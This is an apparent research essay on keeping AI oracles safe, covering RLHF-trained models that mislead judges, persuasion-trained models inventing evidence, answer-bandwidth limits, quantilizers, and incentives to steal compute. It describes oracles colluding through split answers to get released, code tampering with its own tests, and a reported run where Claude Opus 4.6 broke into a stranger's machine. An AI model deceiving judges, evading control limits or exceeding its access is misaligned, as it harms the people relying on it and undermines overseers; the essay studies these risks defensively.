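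Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made a model's answers more persuasive. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 people hired to judge these arguments, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

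| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye. One of its faulty programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The attempt from the model before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent, and its faults were easier to spot. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't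 being lazy.

This was once the best evidence that ordinary training on approval produces misleading answers, but it is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the code. The training setup cut off text that the model needed, so the model often couldn't have worked out the right answer. In the formula, this means that b could rise but c could not.

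Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general ratings. When they switched to a newer base model and made some minor corrections, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little. When they also fixed the main bugs, the result reversed, and RLHF made the model's answers much more accurate. They did not rerun the other two experiments, but they found that about 35 per cent of the programming prompts had also lost part of their text. They say in a forum post about the work that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But Wen and colleagues' experiments no longer show that standard RLHF makes models mislead people when the models have a fair chance of being right.

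The effect is much clearer when the model gets no reward for being truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases from the records of London's Old Bailey, dated 1674 to 1913. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

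With a sceptical juror who began at 10 per cent, training a four-billion-parameter model raised the juror's average change from 0.49 to 0.86. Over 100 training steps, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models put more pressure on the juror. They also invented more claims in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

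Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were invention, misrepresentation and pressure. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Some of the invention wasn't deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their own false claims were true, models with more training were worse at spotting the falsehoods, and all the models did worse in the middle of a trial than outside it. Teaching a model to detect its inventions didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonesty.

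The juror was a language model, so the figures don't measure how much people would have been persuaded. Preference training also doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model that had already learned from examples of persuasive writing changed attitudes no more after further training on preferences than before.

One proposal for helping judges, included in Everitt and colleagues' survey, is a debate in which two systems each defend an answer and attack the other's, and the one that convinces the judge wins. This gives each system a reason to expose the other's made-up claims. Hudson's scheme is also a contest, but it uses a real outcome to decide who was more accurate, whereas a debate still depends on the judge's opinion, so the winner may be wrong.

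A cruder remedy is to show the judge less of the model's output. In the reading task, the model could use a whole argument to win approval. If the judges had seen only its choice of answer, A or B, they would have had to check the passage themselves, and the model could have influenced them only through that choice.

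## How much one answer can carry

A judge who sees only "A" or "B" gets one bit from the model, the information in a choice between two options. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, so an answer with a bandwidth of k bits is one of 2^k possibilities. Reducing the bandwidth doesn't change what the objective rewards, and an oracle limited to one word may still score better by influencing its readers. But it has fewer ways to influence them, and for very short answers we can calculate a limit on the harm it could cause, even if it chose its answers to cause as much as possible.

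### The worst answer on a short list

Suppose an oracle must choose one of N = 2^k permitted answers, and answer a would cause some specified harm with probability h(a). If the operators replaced the oracle with a random draw from the list, the probability of harm would be the average,

p = (h(a₁) + h(a₂) + … + h(a_N)) / N.

The N probabilities therefore add up to N × p. None of them is negative, so none can be larger than the total:

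worst h(a) ≤ N × p = 2^k × p.

However clever the oracle is, the most harm it can do is to pick the worst answer on the list. The table shows the limit when a randomly chosen answer has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Bits | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| A whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.7 | about 1 in 10,000 |
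| One of 1,024 options | 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A probability with six decimal places | 1,000,001 | about 20 | no guarantee |

Few people need a forecast to six decimal places, so code can round every probability to a whole percentage with little loss of useful precision. Rounding guarantees a limit on how much information each forecast can carry. Ordinary prose can carry far more. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, each word can carry about ten bits, so a 200-word answer can carry about 2,000 bits.

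The value of p is hard to establish because it has to be specific to the list and question, and has to assume that readers believe the random answer came from the oracle. If the oracle can say only "it will fail" or "it will survive" about the troubled bank, a random answer starts a run half the time, so p is about 0.52 and the limit is above one. A single bit is enough to ruin the bank. Short answers protect people only when every answer on the list is unlikely to do harm, which the operators have to judge separately for each question. Measuring p is also hard, because they would need about three million harmless trials to be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million.

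The count also has to include every choice the oracle has. If it can decline to answer, that adds one option, and if it can choose when to answer, the number of possible times multiplies the number of options. Outside code can remove the choice of timing by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Staying close to a trusted source

For prose, the uniform draw is a poor starting point, because nearly all random strings of words are gibberish. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts instead from a trusted source of answers, such as those a competent person might write. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes the procedure. The system ranks the source's answers by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the source would give it.

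If the source gives answer a with probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it with probability at most D(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. Picking from the top 10 per cent multiplies expected harm by at most ten, and picking from the top 1 per cent by at most a hundred. When the source draws uniformly from N answers and q is 1/N, the quantilizer picks the best answer, and the limit is again 2^k × p.

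The advantage is that length no longer matters. A 200-word answer drawn from the top tenth departs from the source by only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, although the text could carry 2,000 bits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple, but someone who optimises as hard as possible for the wrong quality might get the rotten one.

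One critic argued on a forum that quantilizers are no improvement on short answers. Given a numbered list of random plans from the quantilizer's source, an optimiser needs only about n bits to point to one in the top 2^−n, so a limit of roughly n bits lets it score at least as well as the quantilizer. This seems right about scores, but it doesn't carry over to harm. Both limits multiply a baseline harm by about 2^n, but the quantilizer's baseline is the harm from a trusted source, while the short answer's is the harm from a random short message, which can be an order to run a dangerous program.

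So much depends on finding a source that deserves the trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests using a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt that asks for the work of a good and capable person. To quantilize, the operators would draw many samples and keep the best. But the model may imitate someone who only thinks he is good, and the more samples they draw, the more likely they are to get something that no ordinary person would write. The method also takes a lot of compute, since ten bits of selection require about a thousand samples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimisation of this general kind is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at everything it does.

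The guarantee also depends on limits to the effects that the score ignores. Suppose half the source's answers do great unscored good and the other half do equally great unscored harm. The source looks harmless on average, but the top-scoring tenth might contain only harmful answers. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers give the best guarantee when there is a ceiling on the unscored good, and no guarantee when the unscored effects have neither a ceiling nor a floor.

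Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In video pinball, for example, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which we assume the designer doesn't want. Programs that maximised the score exploited loopholes like this in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on what the designer actually wanted. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. Selecting among people's answers may add little if imitating them is already good enough.

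### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea of short answers to an oracle that would do anything to escape. They assume that at least one possible output would get it released, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the operators consider safe. If there are too many answers to check one by one, the operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. That estimate is the scheme's weak point, since nobody knows how to make it for a reader much less clever than the oracle.

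Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can receive its score after people have read the answer. In one example, the list contains companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. With N companies, its score is

(N − rank) / (N − 1),

so the best performer earns one point and the worst earns none.

The design works best when announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 5, 4 and 0 per cent if the oracle said nothing, and naming a company adds half a point to its rise. If the oracle names B, B rises by 4.5 per cent and still comes second to A, so the oracle does best by naming A. Now suppose that naming a company adds three points. If the oracle names B, B rises by 7 per cent and comes first. The oracle can then earn full marks by naming either A or B, and its choice decides which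 of them rises most. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions of this second kind the worst ones to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it.

They also suggest a way to score answers that events alone can't settle. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list, the operators can fund that project and another chosen at random, then score the oracle on how much better its choice turned out. That comparison may be a matter of opinion, so the oracle could again try to please the judge, but only through which project it names.

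### Answers that add up

Suppose the operators think that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that two messages that are safe separately can be dangerous together. If nobody can score the first half without the second, both rewards depend on what people do after reading all ten bits, and both oracles gain if the combined message gets them released. The oracles might not need to communicate, as long as each can predict what the other will write. The remedy is to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second.

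A single oracle could do the same if its objective added up rewards over several questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist on "episodic" reward, which amounts to a single-query objective.

A writer on another forum extended the worry to yes/no answers. In the writer's scenario, an oracle answers correctly until people trust it, then uses its answers to spell out a procedure that serves its own goal. Any finite procedure can be written in ones and zeros, so enough yes/no answers can convey it.

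Twenty yes/no answers do allow 2^20 different sequences, as many as one twenty-bit answer. But to use them as a single message, the oracle needs a goal that extends over many questions. A single-query objective gives it no reason to answer question 7 wrongly for the sake of question 300. Someone also has to combine the bits, and one reader asked why anyone would keep asking an oracle whether the next bit is a one.

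Another reader replied that a malicious user might ask for a program that would help him take over the world, one bit at a time. The oracle doesn't have to scheme for this to work. A perfectly myopic oracle that answers every question correctly would deliver the whole program, because each correct bit earns its own score. This seems a better argument than the original one, though it is about misuse and not about the oracle's own incentives.

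A third reader suggested planning all the questions in advance and resetting the oracle after each one. This would stop one answer from influencing the next question, but it wouldn't reduce the number of possible sequences.

The risk depends heavily on whether anybody combines the answers. If a million people each get one unrelated yes/no answer, and each answer has at most a two-in-a-million chance of doing harm, the expected number of harmful answers is at most two. If one person combines twenty answers, the number of possible combinations doubles with each answer, and the limit for a single answer no longer applies to the combined result.

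Quantilizers have the same problem, and MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that they behave poorly in repeated games. If harm depends on a particular pair of answers, two selections from the top tenth can make that pair a hundred times as likely as it was under the source, and ten selections can make a harmful set of ten answers ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the harms of separate decisions are independent, but a message spread over many answers violates that assumption. Bengio and colleagues treat the need for coordination as the main obstacle to danger in their design, since a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which their training doesn't directly reward.

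But accumulation also makes very short answers useful. *Optimiser to Oracle* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a boxed AI whose single output bit reports whether some event would raise a chosen quantity by more than an amount c. Armstrong alters the AI's goal so that it acts as if its output decided whether the event happened, and as if nobody would ever read that output. The AI also loses c points for answering yes, so it answers yes only if it expects the event to be worth more than c. Suppose a city wants to know how much flood damage a barrier would prevent, and the figure could be anything up to £1,024 million. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, would pin down the AI's estimate to within £1 million. The limit has to allow for all ten bits the city receives.

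### What one message does to a reader

For anything as long as a paragraph, calculation doesn't help, and the best evidence comes from experiments on readers. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 24 language models wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. The study used 25,982 US adults in all, and compared the opinions of people who had read one message with those of people who had read none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.77 percentage points towards the message's position. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those human researchers wrote for comparison.

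Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Extrapolating from the best-fitting curve, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model a hundred times the assumed size of the largest ones would gain only about 1.25 points. But as they note in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, they hadn't trained any of the models to persuade. The effects could be larger for a model that had learned to persuade.

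A model can persuade people more in a conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model. Some read a single 200-word message instead. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 per cent) more than reading its message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). The messages alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

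One of their methods also shows roughly how much a little selection for influence can achieve. At each turn, the program generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing the best of 12 takes about 3.6 bits. This selection added 2.32 points to the effect of two open-source models, but only about 0.6 points on average for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

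Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a different result. They ran two studies, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' politics in schools. GPT-4 moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and a six-turn conversation was not clearly better than one generic message. But the studies could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. If conversation adds 41 per cent to a three-point effect, the difference is about 1.2 points, which is below that limit, so both results could be right.

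The most direct test of bandwidth is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems were 4.1 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, its advantage fell to 0.0 points. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

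The restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 14 without the restrictions. The restrictions cut the length of its replies by four-fifths but removed less than a third of the effect. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the results don't show how much of that loss was due to length. The effect of the unrestricted AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people they contacted again five to ten months later.

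All these experiments tried to change political opinions that people already held. Somebody who asks an oracle which of two treatments works better may have no opinion yet and fully intend to act on the answer, so a single word could decide which treatment they choose. The figures are still useful for comparing short messages with long ones, but they probably understate how much people would rely on an oracle they had come to trust.

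### What happens after delivery

If an answer is a program and somebody runs it, it can have effects without persuading anybody. The answer's length limits how many programs the oracle can choose between, but not how long the chosen one runs or what it does, so even a few lines of code can delete a database.

Code can also act before its score is final, because a checking program like DeepSeek's has to run the code to score it. If the code could alter the tests or the recorded result, it could raise its own score within the same query, so the operators need to run it where it can't reach either one.

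A plan takes effect more slowly, through the people who carry it out. They can stop at any step, but only if they notice that something is wrong. A plan also settles many later choices at once.

The reader may also be another AI, such as an agent that reads an oracle's report and then buys something or changes a computer system. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, so the agent may follow a sentence in the report as though its user had written it. Restricting the oracle to a fixed list of answers reduces this risk. If the agent's software accepts only "approve", "reject" or "refer to a person", the oracle can send it less than two bits, and none of the three answers is a new instruction.

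How an answer is used matters as much as its length. Suppose an oracle judges whether a software patch is safe, and a "yes" automatically installs the patch on a million computers. A wrong "yes" is only one bit, but it could do far more damage than a long memo that an engineer reads and throws away.

Suppose an oracle chooses from 1,024 answers, and the probability p that a random one would do harm if a machine carried it out immediately is one in 10,000. By the limit given at the start of this section, the worst answer could then do harm up to about 10 per cent of the time. If human review prevents 99 per cent of the harm that random answers would do, p falls to one in a million and the limit to about one in a thousand. To get the same limit without review, the operators would have to cut the list to about ten answers. Removing the review to save time therefore raises the limit as much as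 adding about 6.6 bits to the answer.

Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument covers only the Predictor, and that somebody could still use it inside a system that acts. For example, a program might start an action whenever the Predictor's probability passes 90 per cent. The program then uses only one bit of the forecast, but that bit can trigger an action without anybody reading it.

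### Attaching an explanation

People usually want reasons as well as a number, and the Scientist AI can return its Explainer's intermediate statements along with its probability. A whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits, and a 200-word explanation could add another 2,000, making the channel hundreds of times wider. But a mathematician can check a proof sketch line by line, which is impossible with a bare "97 per cent" for a conjecture.

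Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who reads the explanation. If the explanation is a complete formal proof, a program can check it and pass on only "valid" or "not valid", so people receive one bit however long the proof is.

People who read the explanation themselves may not check it very well. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up (correlation 0.05). An explanation that nobody checks therefore gives the system more influence without making its readers safer.

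One way to get the benefit is to have a reviewer with enough time and the right expertise read the explanation and check each step, while the person who has to decide sees only the probability and the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer could still be misled, but would at least have time to look things up.

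## How hard and open questions change the incentive

A limit on the length or cost of an answer applies equally to every question, but some questions need much more calculation than others. A question's hardness is the amount of calculation beyond which more stops improving the answer. Extra computing power is usually more valuable on harder questions, so a limit that is strong enough for one question can be too weak for another.

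### The same limits on a harder question

In the earlier model, the chance of a right answer after c units of calculation was 1 − 0.5·e^(−c/10). For a question ten times as hard, 100 takes the place of 10:

p(c) = 1 − 0.5·e^(−c/100).

Under the same cap of 20 units, the chance of a right answer falls from 0.932 to 0.591 on the harder question. Removing the cap can now add up to 0.409 points instead of 0.068. Suppose taking extra computing power lowers the expected score by 0.1 points, perhaps because the operators sometimes catch the theft and deduct points. Theft then lowers the expected score on the easier question but raises it by up to 0.309 on the harder one, even though the system, its objective and the safeguards are the same.

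The other safeguards are also weaker on the harder question. If operators give no points to answers produced with stolen computing, a 7 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter theft on the easier question, but deterring it on the harder one takes a 41 per cent chance. A break-in that uses ten of the 20 units needs a 63 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile on the easier question, but less than 10 per cent on the harder one.

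On the easier question, a penalty of 0.001 points per unit with a cap of 50 units gave the system no incentive to get the cap lifted. On the harder question, it would do best to compute for 161 units, so lifting the cap would gain it about 0.09 points. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. At 0.01 points per unit, the system computes for 16 units on the easier question but guesses at once on the harder one, where computing without the penalty would gain it half a point. Operators could set a separate budget for each question, but they would have to know in advance how hard each one was.

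These gains assume that the system could get unlimited computing, but a real theft brings a finite amount. The table shows how much a system with a budget of 20 units would gain from having ten times as much. The first column is the number in the exponent, which was 10 in the original model.

| Hardness | Chance of a right answer with 20 units | With 200 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | almost 0 |
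| 10 | 0.932 | over 0.999 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.932 | 0.342 |
| 1,000 | 0.510 | 0.591 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.009 |

With a theft penalty of 0.1, theft is worthwhile only in the middle row. The incentive to take a realistic amount of computing is therefore greatest on questions just beyond the system's budget. A few stolen servers would hardly help on much harder questions, which would need computing on a scale closer to the planet in Minsky's example.

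### Questions that may have no answer

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use "computational uncertainty" for doubt that more computing would reduce, as opposed to doubt that comes from too little data. More computing doesn't remove the second kind. For example, nobody can calculate tomorrow's lottery numbers from today's newspapers with any amount of computing.

A system may not know whether more computing could settle a question. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, so a search for a proof would never succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that a proof exists and that, if it does, every 100 units of searching have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. After 300 units without success, the chance that a proof exists has fallen to about 5 per cent. A system penalised for computing would give up at some point, but one without that penalty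 would keep searching.

The operators can also accept "unknown" as an answer and give it b points. Unlimited computing is then worth at most the smaller of 1 − p and 1 − b. On the harder question, a reward of 0.3 changes nothing, because an attempt is worth 0.591. A reward of 0.6 makes the system say "unknown", but lowers the value of unlimited computing only from 0.409 to 0.4. A reward of 0.92 lowers it to 0.08, so a theft that loses the system 0.1 points is no longer worthwhile. The system would still answer the easier question, where it is 93.2 per cent sure, but would say "unknown" whenever it was less than 92 per cent sure. That might suit a hospital, but not somebody who wants a best guess.

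Smaller rewards have more influence on a system's behavior when it has almost no chance of success. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to quit an impossible task and broke into a stranger's machine. A working way to report failure might have ended that run.

The Scientist AI can express doubt as a probability, and its designers describe a classifier that labels probabilities near 1 "true", those near 0 "false" and the rest "unknown". In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues specify that only the code around the Predictor can withhold an answer, so the Predictor cannot influence anyone by not answering.

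### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers a real comparison, because in 2026 AI systems solved problems of very different hardness, including the one in Minsky's story.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. They formed 372 groups of related results, about one for every eleven problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure. An exception was a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up people edited to make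 it easier to read.

Not all of the proofs were correct. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. At that time, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The amount of computing varied enormously between projects. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 for each result. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. At the other extreme was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes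 Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work for about 50 hours on a related problem. It then ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes itself, which is 176 times as many agent-hours. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* puts the spending in the millions of dollars. The agents could exchange messages and run code, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*

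People decided to use so much compute. After hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI's researchers set the model to work on the rest, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the directions, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude's share of the work grew, and International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that it "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, specialists confirmed with several independent programs that it was correct, although Alpöge doesn't yet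 understand all of it.

Minsky's story depends on a question too hard to answer with ordinary amounts of computing. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be that hard, since a mathematician and a model proved it in weeks. Further calculation would also add little once a proof has been checked, because the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs had bugs that hid the same mistake. The residual-doubt argument still applies in principle, but the remaining doubt is tiny.

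Yudkowsky found the news alarming all the same. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him as saying that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The article also says that skill at mathematics may not carry over to messier work. Yudkowsky's point is about what such systems can do, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to find more computing power if it looks.

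These projects did not test whether the model would look for more computing. OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents far more computing than it had used on the related problem, so they had less reason to take any. Alpöge steered Claude through weeks of work, which is very different from a single query. The October evaluation came closest to a single-query setting, but OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning cover only ten groups of successful results. Summaries for the thousands of other problems would be more useful, because the model may have run out of ideas or computing on those. Even then, a proper test would need a question that requires slightly more than the budget allows and some way for the model to exceed that budget.

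### One right answer, or many

The question "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" has one right answer, but the request "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" may have many. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is valid, it deserves the same score as Alpöge's.

The openness of a query is the number of different answers that would score about as well as the best one. Bandwidth is the total number of answers the system can give, including those that would score worse. If 1,024 answers tie for the best score, the system has ten bits of free choice. A single-query objective gives it no reason to prefer one of the tied answers to another. But if training has also left it with some other preference, even a very weak one, that preference can determine which of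 them it gives without lowering the score.

This is why Bengio and colleagues consider it critical that the Scientist AI have only one valid probability for each query. Suppose the right probability is 69.2 per cent. Reporting 80 per cent instead would add about 0.012 to the expected squared error, so a predictor with a hidden preference would have to accept a larger error to act on it. Reporting 70 per cent would add only 0.000064, yet it would trigger a program that acts on any forecast of 70 per cent or more. A unique answer removes exact ties, but the operators still need to avoid letting important decisions depend on tiny differences between forecasts.

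Impossible premises bring the ties back. The probability of y given x is

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If somebody asks for the chance of rain tomorrow given that 7 is an even number, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Any answer fits, so training has no basis for penalising one more than another. This is related to the fact in logic that every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

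A question with a nearly impossible premise has a unique correct answer, but a tiny estimation error can change the system's answer a lot. Suppose x has a probability of one in a billion, and x and y together have a probability of 0.3 in a billion. The probability of y given x is then 30 per cent. If the system overestimates the joint probability by half a billionth, its answer becomes 80 per cent. An error that small would go unnoticed in almost any other question.

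Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that checks queries and answers before they take effect. It should reject contradictory premises. It should also reject premises below some small probability, especially where harm could result, or pass the query to a person. Their 2026 paper states the condition more exactly: the target probability is unique whenever the premise and the training data together have a probability above zero.

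But it can be very hard to tell whether a premise is impossible. Until November 2026, a mathematician could reasonably ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were false. A careful predictor might have given that premise a 1 per cent chance, far too high for the guardrail to reject. We now know that the premise contradicts the axioms, so there was never one right probability for anything that depended on it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that working out logical implications can take a lot of computing, and they don't assume that the Predictor will always manage it. If it is too hard to work out that a premise is impossible, the Predictor can be left with an open question, one that has no single right answer.

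As a safety measure, the operators can ask the Predictor to assume that nobody will see its answer, which is in effect what a counterfactual oracle does. This can create the problem, because the answer becomes undefined if the assumption conflicts with the training data. One suggestion in the 2025 paper is to run a second copy of the system to judge whether showing the first one's answer would do harm. The second copy can block the answer but can't change it.

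### Proofs, forecasts, essays and plans

An open question, meaning one with many right answers, needn't be dangerous. A theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, but if people see only a checking program's verdict, it hardly matters which one the system picked. People do read forecasts and act on them. A forecast ordinarily has one right answer, but it can have more when publishing it changes the outcome, as with the bank for which either 5 or 99 per cent would be correct.

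An essay question has many acceptable answers, and a person judges them. Essays for and against zoos could earn the same mark, so the system can choose which view to promote without losing points. The Scientist AI's Predictor avoids this by accepting only statements that are true or false. Bengio and colleagues count "Red is the best color" as invalid, and would turn it into a statement about who prefers red. The Predictor could estimate how likely a particular reader is to enjoy an essay, but another component would have to write it.

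A plan is as open as an essay, and its readers mean to carry it out.

### When the answer is a plan

Suppose a health ministry asks for a plan to rid a region of malaria in ten years, and the score is the estimated chance that the plan will work. One plan spends this year's budget on mosquito nets and has a 30 per cent chance. Another begins by securing ten years of funding, hiring the best staff and making sure that no later government can cancel the programme. This second plan has a 60 per cent chance, so it scores higher.

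The system has no use for money or political protection, and it has no stake in what happens after it delivers the answer. But the plan runs for ten years, and both would help it succeed over that time. Good plans tend to involve gathering resources and keeping options open, whoever carries them out. A request for a plan therefore brings instrumental reasoning back in the content of the answer, even if the system has no instrumental goals of its own.

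Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chess in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A strong chess program defends its queen tenaciously, and they argue that this tenacity is a property of the winning moves more than of the mind that finds them. On this view, a system without desires would still write ruthless plans if those were the plans that worked.

An older debate was about whether human review makes this safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which finds a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Yudkowsky replied that a map program can rank routes well because travel time is close to what drivers care about. He argued that a planner with a harder goal must search far more options with a much worse measure of what people want, and the person reading its best plan may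 not see what is wrong with it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that people would keep reading the plans. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that can act will be more useful than systems that only advise, and will learn better because they can choose their own calculations and data. It predicts that anyone who insists on approving each step will lose to competitors who don't. This is a strong argument about what people will build, and the agents now in everyday use support it, but it doesn't show that a system limited to advice would itself try to become an agent.

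In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished a system that reasons about how someone could reach a goal from one that chooses its words as a means to a goal of its own. A historian, for example, can explain how a general seized power without wanting power. The distinction seems right, and a system of the first kind would not manipulate people. But people could still carry out a harmful plan that it wrote with no goal of its own.

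The 2025 Scientist AI paper concedes much of this. Bengio and colleagues write that asking their system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward. They worry, among other things, that picking plans that are likely to succeed may be equivalent to maximising a reward.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 99 per cent of the plans that people write are decent and 1 per cent are ruthless, and that a ruthless plan works 80 per cent of the time. For an easy goal, decent plans work 90 per cent of the time. If we draw a plan at random from those that succeed, the chance that it is ruthless is

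(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.009.

If a goal is so hard that decent plans work only 1 per cent of the time, rather than 90 per cent, the chance that a successful plan is ruthless rises to about 45 per cent. Asking only for success at a difficult goal selects for ruthlessness, even though nobody has rewarded it and even if the predictor is completely honest.

They also worry that when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans chosen will tend to exploit loopholes in those rules. They propose having the guardrail check plans against many readings of a rule and reject a plan that is too likely to break any plausible one. If a separate agent does the planning, as in the software-patch example from *AI Safety*, that agent needs its own safety argument, because the one in the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor.

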